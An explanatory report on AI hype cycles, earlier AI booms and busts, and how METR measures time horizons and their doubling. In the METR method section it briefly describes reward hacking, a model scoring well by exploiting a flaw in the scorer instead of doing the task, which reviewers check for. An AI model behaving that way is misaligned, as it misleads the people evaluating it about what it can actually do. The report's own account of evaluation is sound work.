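# Hype cycles in AI and whether AI capabilities will keep growing exponentially

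## What do "hype" and "exponential growth" mean for AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming or reading medical scans. Since the 1950s the field has gone through several hype cycles, in which expectations of a technology rise beyond what it delivers and then fall, sometimes followed by steady use. The research firm Gartner publishes a well-known model of this pattern. After the deep falls, funding and interest dried up for years, in periods researchers call AI winters. In the 2020s AI has improved fast by most measures. Many of the people who build it expect the improvement to continue exponentially, while others think the improvement is overstated or expect another fall. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from people using "progress", "exponential"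 and "overstated" to mean different things.

### How developers build a model

This report is mostly about large language models, which take in text and produce text. Each is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The most capable models at a given date are called frontier models. Developers make large language models in stages.

In pretraining, the network predicts the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The total amount of calculation is called the training compute.

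Developers track pretraining with a single number, the pretraining loss or log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged with the same calculation for every other token in the text. A probability of 0.5 gives a value of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11, so a lower loss means better prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing what pretraining produces.

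Post-training comes next, and its most important part is now reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts many tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. RL works best on verifiable tasks, which can be checked quickly and reliably, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, credits RL with gains in coding and mathematics. It also notes that RL is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. The training method itself is therefore a reason to expect uneven progress. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which uses more computing power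 when the model runs but helps on hard problems.

The stages of training don't always advance together. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that nearly all the company's progress in that time came from post-training. Pretraining then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Someone judging by pretraining loss alone in 2025 would have wrongly concluded that AI had stalled.

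An agent is a model plus software, called scaffolding or a harness, that lets it run code, browse the web, keep notes and work step by step until it finishes a task. In Raschka's summary, pretraining supplies the knowledge, post-training makes it accessible, and the harness lets the model apply it. Capability therefore means what the model and harness can do together when set up properly, and a better harness can raise it without changing the model's weights.

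Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of PhD-level science questions, and the score is the percentage a model gets right. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, instead reports a time horizon. This is the length of tasks a model can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans.

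### Four quantities that move separately

Arguments about AI progress often mix up four things. Expectations are what people believe AI can do now or will do soon. Measured capability is how well models score on tests. Usefulness is how using the systems affects real work, and investment is the money that companies and shareholders put in. Hype means that expectations are too high relative to the other three, which can be true even while all four are rising.

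After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, expectations for AI fell even though measured capability had risen. Some observers had seen good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by then, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, a post on the forum LessWrong. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks.) GPT-5's actual time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, about 50% longer than the 1 hour 32 minutes of OpenAI's earlier model o3, according to figures in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the same forum. ryan_greenblatt estimated that progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate.

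Usefulness changed separately from capability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, report that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users had been using the slower "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release. GPT-5 chose between models automatically, which brought that existing capability to far more people. Investment did not follow the public mood. That October, Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* described a world that had staked trillions of dollars on continued growth.

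Expectations can also rise while usefulness falls. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which software developers believed AI was making them more productive, but it slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks. A small gain in capability can also bring a large gain in usefulness. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these tools closely, thought that two models released in late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, were only incrementally better than their predecessors, but good enough to solve many harder coding problems.

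Expectations can also be too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), a METR researcher revisits forecasts she made in mid-January for all of 2026. Within weeks, her software engineering forecasts looked much too conservative to her.

### The shapes of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time, so its growth is always proportional to its size. Axios describes "exponential" as a number that "keeps going up faster", which is partly right but too broad. The sequence 1, 4, 9, 16 rises by a larger step each time but is not exponential. Exponential growth can also be slow. Savings at 1% interest grow exponentially and take about 70 years to double.

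Linear growth adds the same amount each period. Faster-than-exponential growth multiplies the amount by a factor that keeps rising. Logistic growth, the S-curve, starts out almost exponentially, slows as it nears a ceiling and then flattens. The table below compares these three with exponential growth from the same starting point. The logistic column follows the formula $33/(1+32\cdot 2^{-t})$, where $t$ is the year and 33 is the ceiling.

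| Year | Linear (add 1) | Exponential (double) | Faster than exponential (times 2, then 3, then 4...) | Logistic (ceiling 33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 | 16.5 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 5,040 | 22.0 |
| 7 | 8 | 128 | 40,320 | 26.4 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 362,880 | 29.3 |

For the first three years, the exponential and logistic columns differ by less than 20%, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. By year 8, the exponential value is almost nine times the logistic one. People can look at the same AI data and disagree about what comes next mainly because the two kinds of growth are hard to tell apart early on.

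The logistic column reaches its inflection point in year 5, at half the ceiling. Until then, each year's gain is at least as large as the last, and afterwards the gains shrink. In everyday speech, "inflection point" means nearly the opposite. Willison used the term for the arrival of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 because things seemed to him to take off.

History has examples of each curved shape, some of which Bengio and colleagues present in scenarios drawn up with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that does economic research. The speed of passenger aircraft rose quickly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at around 500 knots. Computing power on chips doubled about every two years for five decades, a pattern known as Moore's law. DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 because new methods kept replacing old ones. Axios notes that Moore's law eventually ran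 into physical limits, so a long exponential may turn out to be the lower part of an S-curve.

Exponential growth is usually described by its doubling time, $T$. A quantity that starts at $x_0$ grows to $x_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$ after time $t$. For modest rates, dividing 70 by the yearly percentage growth gives $T$ in years. Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in growth. ryan_greenblatt's post put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. The slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, and the faster one by 6.5. Over three years, the multiples are 37 and roughly 280.

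Charts of AI progress often have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 50 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on such a chart because each doubling adds the same height and takes the same time. In symbols, $\log_2 x = \log_2 x_0 + t/T$, a line with slope $1/T$. Faster-than-exponential growth bends upwards, and a logistic curve starts straight and then flattens.

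A straight-line fall in log-perplexity means that perplexity falls by a constant percentage each year. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight segments to OpenAI's figures, with log-perplexity falling by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year since. Perplexity therefore went from falling roughly 2% a year to roughly 14% a year. This change shows that progress sped up, but it does not by itself show faster-than-exponential growth, which would require the rate to keep rising.

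The choice of measure also affects the shape of the growth curve. Unlike a time horizon, a benchmark scored in percent has a maximum, so its curve has to flatten near 100% however good the models become.

### What "overstated" can mean

People who call AI progress overstated may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

AI test scores may be inflated. The usual cause is contamination, which happens when test questions are in the training data and the model memorises answers it could not have worked out. Bengio and colleagues note that most developers do not track or disclose contamination. The natural way to check for it is to test the model on new, unpublished questions.

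Critics may also accept the scores but deny that they carry over to work. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) uses the bar exam as its example. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of test takers, but the exam puts too much weight on subject knowledge and too little on a lawyer's practical skills, which are far harder to test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a similar gap in time horizons, the length of tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, the horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its internal work.

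The remaining claim is that the trend is too steep to last, even if today's figures are sound. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, accepted the tenfold yearly growth in its title as real but predicted a slower pace by 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizable share of compute spending and developers could no longer scale it up so quickly.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. If real-work horizons were always one thirty-third of benchmark horizons, the two would grow at the same rate. Thirty-three-fold is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, real work would trail the benchmarks by about 20 months. A growing ratio of benchmark to real-work horizons would be much more damaging to forecasts, and Naam argues that the ratio is growing.

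### The main positions

Some people expect exponential growth to continue. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, sees no sign so far that the current approach is hitting a wall. Others expect a plateau because, as Axios argues, every real exponential eventually flattens. The two views conflict only when people specify how many doublings are left, since hardly anyone thinks growth can go on forever.

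A third camp expects progress to accelerate because AI is starting to do AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop: more capable models supply more research labour, and the larger total research effort produces more capable models. This loop is known as recursive self-improvement (RSI). The main recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concludes that capabilities are advancing at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

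Narayanan and Kapoor hold that capability may well advance quickly while diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, stays slow, because people, firms and laws take time to adapt. Their claim is about usefulness, while the other camps are arguing about capability, so it could be right whichever of those camps is right. They say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it.

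## What happened in earlier AI booms?

Governments and investors lost patience with AI in the mid-1960s, the early 1970s and the late 1980s, each time after confident forecasts had failed. People who call AI overhyped today often cite this history. It supports part of their case, but the obstacles and what happened to funding differed from one boom to the next.

### The ten-year forecasts of 1957

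On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh that he had written with Allen Newell, his partner in building some of the first AI programs. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The speech was published as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), and a Conversable Economist blog post, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), reproduces the predictions.

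They had some grounds for this. Their own program could find proofs of theorems in logic, a computer at the University of Illinois composed counterpoint, and another machine played a fair game of checkers. Simon warned his audience that successful examples were still very few. He had much less evidence that such programs would work on larger problems. The chess prediction came true only in 1997, 30 years late.

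Expectations had spread well beyond researchers by 1964, when Burck's *Will the computer outwit man*, published in Fortune magazine, discussed the fear that computers would push most people into "a humiliating and intolerably inferior role".

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation was the first area of AI to lose its funding. The US Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation wanted Russian scientific papers in English without paying human translators. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated selected Russian sentences into readable English, such as "Gasoline is prepared by chemical methods from crude oil."

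Ten years later the three agencies asked for an independent assessment, and the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), includes four newer systems' translations of the same Russian article about space biology. One system translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". Others left Russian words in the text or gave the reader several translations of a word to choose from. The committee pointed out that the 1954 sentences were easier to read.

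Ambiguous words were the obstacle to machine translation. A demonstration can use only sentences whose words have one likely translation, but ordinary text is full of words with several, and choosing among them takes some knowledge of the subject. Victor Yngve, who worked on translation at MIT, called this a "semantic barrier". In a test with physics texts, people reading raw machine output were 21% slower than people reading a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Human editors could repair the output, but at Georgetown this cost more than translating the text by hand. There was also little need for machine translation, since about 500 translators were looking for work through the Washington employment service, which had no full-time vacancies to offer them.

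Hutchins (1996) objects in *ALPAC* that the committee compared general-purpose systems, two of them still prototypes, with a small demonstration built for a fixed set of sentences. This is a fair defence of the later engineers, but it also shows how easily the sponsors could have misjudged machine translation's prospects, since they had only the demonstration to judge by.

ALPAC put federal spending over the decade at about $20 million. Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is closer, because the total includes computer equipment and research that had little to do with translation. He also thinks the usual story of a sudden halt is exaggerated. Georgetown's funding had ended in 1963, before ALPAC first met, and a project at the University of Texas lasted until 1975. The Air Force, the largest funder, had cut its annual spending from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, although it spent heavily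 again in 1964.

Still, the report did great damage to machine translation research. Nelson (1967), writing in Science, counted only a few American institutions that still had projects, and Hutchins (2014) writes that US research on machine translation virtually ended for over a decade, while work continued in Canada, France and Germany. The committee had wanted language research as a whole to continue, and its chairman recommended $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics, more than the agencies had spent on machine translation in an average year. But most people concluded from the report that machine translation had failed.

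### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In 1973, the whole field of AI came under scrutiny in Britain. The Science Research Council, which funded university science, had asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to survey AI as an outsider. His survey opens the *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), which also includes other scientists' replies. Lighthill saw respectable if disappointing progress in practical automation and in computer models of the brain. He was much harsher about the work meant to connect them, which he called "building robots" and which included general problem solving. As late as 1972, some scientists wrote to him that an all-purpose intelligence might arrive in the 1980s.

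He singled out one general cause of the disappointments, the combinatorial explosion. The number of ways to combine the items in a problem grows explosively as the problem gets larger. Chess gives a rough idea of the arithmetic. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, a program that looks $d$ moves ahead faces about $35^d$ lines of play, which is 1.5 million for four moves and over 2 trillion for eight. A computer 1,000 times as fast can look only

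$$\frac{\log 1000}{\log 35} \approx 1.9$$

moves further in the same time. Exponential growth in computing power therefore produces only linear growth in depth. Lighthill argued that the explosion had cancelled out the benefit of faster computers in automatic theorem proving in just this way. The programs that did work, he wrote, worked because people had put a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject into them. His best example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements.

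John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that they usually called a device that reduces it a "heuristic". In the chess example, a heuristic that left six moves worth considering in each position would let the faster computer look nearly four moves further, which is a larger gain than without the heuristic but still a linear one.

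McCarthy also disputed Lighthill's use of conventional engineering as a standard for AI. Lighthill had praised a conventionally engineered automatic landing system for aircraft. McCarthy replied that it worked because radio signals gave the plane's exact position and the runway was clear, and that landing on an unmarked dirt strip with cows on it would require AI. But he conceded that some researchers had published predictions based on general problem-solving schemes that turned out not to be general. He had bet £250 that chess programs would get beyond the level of an experienced amateur by 1978.

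Lighthill was largely right about the methods of his time but predicted later progress poorly. He wrote that recognising handwriting appeared "completely out of reach" and that money spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". Computers now do both routinely, using methods that learn from many examples. But in Britain, the academic establishment and the Council lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Research continued on a smaller scale until planning for a large new programme began in 1982.

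### Expert systems, Lisp machines and the Fifth Generation

Lighthill had written that programs worked only when they contained detailed knowledge of one field. In the next boom, companies sold programs of this kind, called expert systems. An expert system stores specialist knowledge, looks up whatever matches the case at hand and draws inferences from it. MYCIN, for example, matched symptoms to possible diseases and asked for further tests to decide between them. Simon's *Artificial Intelligence Current Status and Future Potential*, a talk from the boom years, lists other systems that interpreted oil-well measurements or configured computers for customers. He thought that small memories and slow processors had held back such applications, and that cheap memory had now made them realistic.

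Knowledge was a harder problem for expert systems than memory. Engineers had to get the knowledge from human experts, write it down as rules and revise the rules whenever the work changed. Each added rule made the interactions harder to predict, and a case that nobody had foreseen could produce nonsense. The systems did not learn to correct these problems themselves, so a bigger system needed more expert labour.

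Many developers ran these programs on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for Lisp, the programming language that McCarthy had created for AI. Cheaper general-purpose workstations soon ran them well enough. Symbolics, a leading maker of Lisp machines, filed for bankruptcy protection in 1993, and its assets sold for about $535,000 two years later. These figures come from *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026) ("We studied 914 AI companies and came to understand bubbles anew"), a study by the Chinese research outlet Beating published on the business site Huxiu. Lisp machines failed as a business because ordinary computers had improved, not because AI had hit a technical limit. Attendance at the main American AI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993.

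Japan's Fifth Generation project was the most ambitious publicly funded AI project of the period. The trade ministry launched it in 1982 as a ten-year programme to build computers that would reason over large stores of knowledge and converse in ordinary language. The design used many processors at once to derive conclusions from stated facts and rules. Researchers built working machines, but by the time the project wound down in the early 1990s, ordinary computers had caught up and hardly anyone wanted to buy the specialised ones. The government had spent more than ¥50 billion. The project made inference faster, but people still had to supply the knowledge, which had already been a problem for earlier systems.

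### What 239 promises show

The Beating study tries to measure this history by tracing the funding, valuations, founders and outcomes of 914 companies that mattered in 15 successive AI themes, from expert systems to large language models. It drew the companies from industry rankings, stock exchange listings, databases of failed companies and research reports. It also collected 239 public promises and predictions with a stated target year, beginning with Simon and Newell's.

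In the study, about 10% of promises came true on time. That is a share of 124 promises, of which 13 were kept on time, 5 were kept late, 17 were partly kept and 89 are still unmet. The study covers 239 promises in total, and many of the other 115 are probably not yet due. The five late promises took 1.8 to 3.7 times as long as promised. For the 89 unmet ones, the median wait so far is also 3.7 times the promised period. Self-driving accounts for 95 of the 239 promises, and companies have kept 6 of them.

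Elon Musk made 78 of the promises, and 5 of those came true on time. Without his promises, between 46 and 119 remain, depending on how many of his belong to the 124, and 8 of those were kept on time. That is a rate of 7% to 17%, so his promises alone do not explain the low figure.

Selection is a harder problem, because a promise is more likely to enter a collection like this if it was bold enough for the press to report and for people to remember. A firm that says it will ship an upgrade next spring, and does so, gets little attention. The collection also misses forecasts that were too cautious, like those of the METR researcher who underestimated 2026, because nobody announces what they will fail to build by a given year. The 10% is therefore a reasonable guide to bold, dated announcements by people with something to sell, but not an estimate of how often forecasts about AI are wrong.

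Beating's other main finding is that money tends to move between AI themes without leaving AI. Funding for office automation and other business AI fell by 86% from its 2021 level, and funding for computer vision fell by 67% from its 2020 peak. Yet worldwide private investment in AI fell only 28% between 2021 and 2023, and by 2025 it was 2.4 times its 2021 level. The study treats the late 1980s as the only time when money and people left AI at the same time.

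This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because the worldwide investment series begins in 2013, so it contains only one real downturn and excludes the government cuts of the 1960s and 1970s. Some of the apparent movement of capital between themes may also be companies replacing unfashionable descriptions of themselves with fashionable ones. The finding does show that a collapse in one kind of AI company need not spread to the rest.

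### Does the hype cycle describe what happens?

Gartner's model, which dates from 1995, turns such stories into a general curve of expectations over time. It has five stages:

1. In the innovation trigger, a breakthrough or demonstration attracts attention before there is much of a product.
2. At the peak of inflated expectations, publicity about a few successes makes the technology look more capable than it is.
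3. In the trough of disillusionment, projects disappoint, interest falls and some suppliers fail.
4. On the slope of enlightenment, the surviving suppliers improve their products, and users learn where they help.
5. On the plateau of productivity, mainstream use spreads because the benefits are clear.

Gartner's analysts place technologies on the hype cycle curve by judgement, and the vertical axis has no unit, which makes the model hard to test. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for the pattern in Gartner's own records and found inconsistencies. They thought researchers could better study peaks and disappointments within existing models of how technologies mature.

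In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly hype cycle charts of emerging technologies since 2000. Of more than 200 technologies, only a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, had moved along the curve roughly as the model predicts. More than 50 appeared for a single year. Gartner can drop a technology from a chart because it renamed it or lost interest, so a disappearance doesn't prove that the technology failed. But only a few percent of the technologies visibly followed the model, so it is a poor basis for predicting that a crash or a recovery must come next.

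Some supporters make the model even more flexible. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, argues that AI is many tools, each at a different point on the curve. That is plausible, and Stringham sees many of these tools in use because his business helps companies adopt AI. But if each tool can be at any stage, almost any outcome fits the model.

AI technologies have a mixed record of recovering from busts. According to Beating, funding for self-driving companies fell from $11.1 billion in 2021 to $1.7 billion in 2023, then rose to $18.7 billion in the first 11 months of 2026. Not all of the companies recovered, since Waymo alone took 68% of the money raised from 2024 to 2026. Lisp machines never came back. Machine translation did, but mostly with a different method. The systems people use today learn from examples, whereas those of the 1960s relied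 on dictionaries and hand-written rules.

### "AI was overhyped before, so it is now"

The earlier AI busts do not prove that the current boom will end the same way. There were only three, and they differed: one concerned a single application, one was largely British, and one was partly a shake-out among hardware makers. The sample is also biased, since people remember these episodes because they were busts. Technologies that go on to succeed often attract inflated expectations too, so hype is weak evidence of whether a technology will stall. In 2020, Conversable Economist accepted that the overoptimism of 1957 proved nothing about later optimism, but suspected that experts excited by their field tend to understate its difficulties.

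That weaker claim has good support, and it applies mainly to predicted dates. If a forecast says an AI product will arrive in three years, there is reason to expect a longer wait. Missed forecasts are not a reason to discount a capability that researchers have already measured. However, the history does give reason to doubt that every measured capability will carry over to real work. The 1954 translation demonstration misled people because its sentences were easier than ordinary text.

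Two other causes of past busts are present today. Optimistic timetables still help companies raise money before they have a product, as Beating points out. Funding also still depends on relatively few decision-makers, although these are now mostly large technology companies and their lenders rather than government agencies. If several of them changed their minds at once, the money could disappear quickly.

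The technical obstacles have changed much more. The search programs Lighthill reviewed gained little from faster computers, and expert systems could grow only as fast as people could write rules. Today's models learn most of what they know from data during training, and so far they have kept improving with more computing power. The economic objection to machine translation has also gone. ALPAC found that human translators were better and cheaper, but many people now pay for AI because they find it useful.

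None of this rules out a new obstacle, such as the difficulty of using reinforcement learning on work that nobody can check quickly. The clearest sign that the old problem had returned would be a long period in which developers multiplied training compute but their models barely improved.

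## How fast are measured capabilities rising?

Recent measurements show no stall. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the length of software tasks frontier models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's first estimate of the doubling time, in March 2025, was about seven months. These estimates are among the most quoted figures on the pace of AI. They depend on which tasks are used, how people are timed and what curve is fitted, and some of these choices affect the estimates far more than others.

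### From tasks to a time horizon

METR's method starts with a set of tasks. Version 1.1, from January 2026, used 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A short task might be looking up a fact, and a longer one might be training a program that sorts data into categories. Each task comes with written instructions and an automatic scorer. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task must also be a coherent piece of work that people can't easily split up. A thousand one-hour maths problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could do them side by side.

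METR then times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. Usually about four people attempt each task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings, for example because too few people succeeded, and it used an expert's estimate instead. The 29% figure comes from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians.

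Next, METR puts the AI model in a harness, adjusts the setup on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the model six times on every task in the main set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scorer instead of doing the task.

The result is a long list of successes and failures, each with a human time attached. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to this list. It has the same mathematical form as the S-curve of growth, but here it describes how success falls as tasks get longer:

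$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

Here $p(t)$ is the model's probability of success on a task that takes people $t$ minutes, and the fraction on the left is the odds of success. A higher $\alpha$ means a more capable model. Each doubling of task length lowers the logarithm of the odds by $\beta$, so a high $\beta$ means that success drops off steeply. To find the horizon at a success rate $q$, METR looks for the task length at which the curve passes through $q$:

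$$t_q = 2^{\left(\alpha-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)/\beta}$$

At 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. At 80% the odds are four to one, and their logarithm is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

GPT-5 makes a convenient example. METR's original figures for it, which tdo lists, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Going from 25 minutes to 137 minutes takes 2.45 doublings, over which the log odds fall by 1.39. That gives $\beta \approx 1.39/2.45 \approx 0.565$, and $\alpha \approx 0.565 \times \log_2 137 \approx 4.01$. With both numbers in hand, the formula predicts GPT-5's success at any length:

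| Time the task takes people | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. GPT-5 should fail about one in 16 five-minute tasks and complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks. On the same curve, its 99% horizon is about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them well would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could make the result unreliable.

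The 80% horizon is also less independent of the 50% horizon than it looks, because the fitted curve has only two parameters and can't fit the easy and hard ends separately. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) pointed out that if a model gets better at tasks it usually fails, the curve becomes flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it has lost no ability.

### What a horizon does not mean

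A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans two hours, not to how long an AI works alone. When AI agents succeed, they are typically several times faster.

METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its chance of success therefore varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each, and running it again would help with only some of its failures.

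The people METR times are also new to the task, more like a freelancer on the first day than an employee who knows the code, the customers and last week's conversations. An AI with an eight-hour horizon can do many tasks that would take such a freelancer a day, but the employee would need less than a day for the same tasks.

METR's time horizon applies only to the kinds of task in its test set. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with longer or shorter horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score, and the agents METR tested did worse on messier tasks.

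### How the doubling time fell

METR's estimates of the doubling time differ partly because they cover different models and use different tasks.

| Published | Tasks and models | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Original tasks, models from 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | Version 1.1, models from 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 | Version 1.1, models from 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
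| November 2026 | Updated tasks | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The seemingly sudden acceleration from a doubling time of seven months to one of 131 days comes partly from leaving out early models and partly from changing the tasks. In the results METR published with version 1.1, the doubling time since 2019 was 196 days with either set of tasks, although METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. Counting only models since 2023 shortened it to 165 days on the old tasks, and switching to the new tasks shortened it to 131. Each change therefore accounts for about half of the difference between 196 and 131 days.

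The new tasks made the line steeper because they lowered its early end and raised its late end. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. On the new set, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11%. METR thinks the new tasks are better but probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones, so version 1.1 measures something slightly different.

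Sampling error is large too. The 95% confidence intervals are 107 to 161 days for the 131-day figure and 129 to 211 days for the older 165-day figure, so they overlap considerably. Press reports can also confuse the estimates. Newsroom America, for instance, gives four months as the doubling time in METR's original chart, which fits the later estimate of 131 days but not the one from March 2025.

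By early 2026 the best models were also nearing the limit of what the new task set could measure. In March, Planned Obsolescence reported that METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The interval became so wide because the 50% point had moved to task lengths where METR had few tasks. Suppose a model completes 80% of eight-hour tasks and the set contains almost nothing longer. METR then has to infer from the slope of the curve, $\beta$, where success would drop to 50%. The model's horizon is about 44 hours if $\beta$ is 0.565, as it was for GPT-5, but 21 hours if $\beta$ is 1. The estimate of $\beta$ depends on a handful of results on long tasks, and METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks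 of eight hours or more.

Small decisions in the analysis begin to matter in this range. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that it had made a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted parameters from becoming extreme. Correcting the mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less.

### The update of November 2026

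METR responded with a new set of tasks, many of which should take people far longer than the old ones. On the new tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models reach a horizon of up to 27 hours, or nearly three and a half eight-hour days. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about one hour. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take people about a working week. That would be closer to 40 hours, so METR's own figure is safer to use.

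Growth from one hour to 27 is 4.75 doublings. Over the 20 months between the two reports, that is one doubling every 4.2 months, a little slower than METR's fitted 3.6, so the headline rate and the headline horizon roughly agree. The difference isn't strong evidence of anything, since the two horizons come from different tasks and METR fitted its rate to many models, while this calculation uses only two.

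METR also compared the models directly with skilled humans on its coding and optimisation tasks, and the models usually matched or beat them. This is more persuasive than the 27-hour horizon, because the horizon depends on knowing how long tasks take humans and a comparison of results doesn't. According to Faisal, the human times in the new task set are mostly estimates. If experts tend to guess twice the true time for long tasks, the true horizon is nearer 14 hours.

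The most novel part of the update is a set of tasks that need judgment, which METR chose for their relevance to automating AI research. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff rated none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

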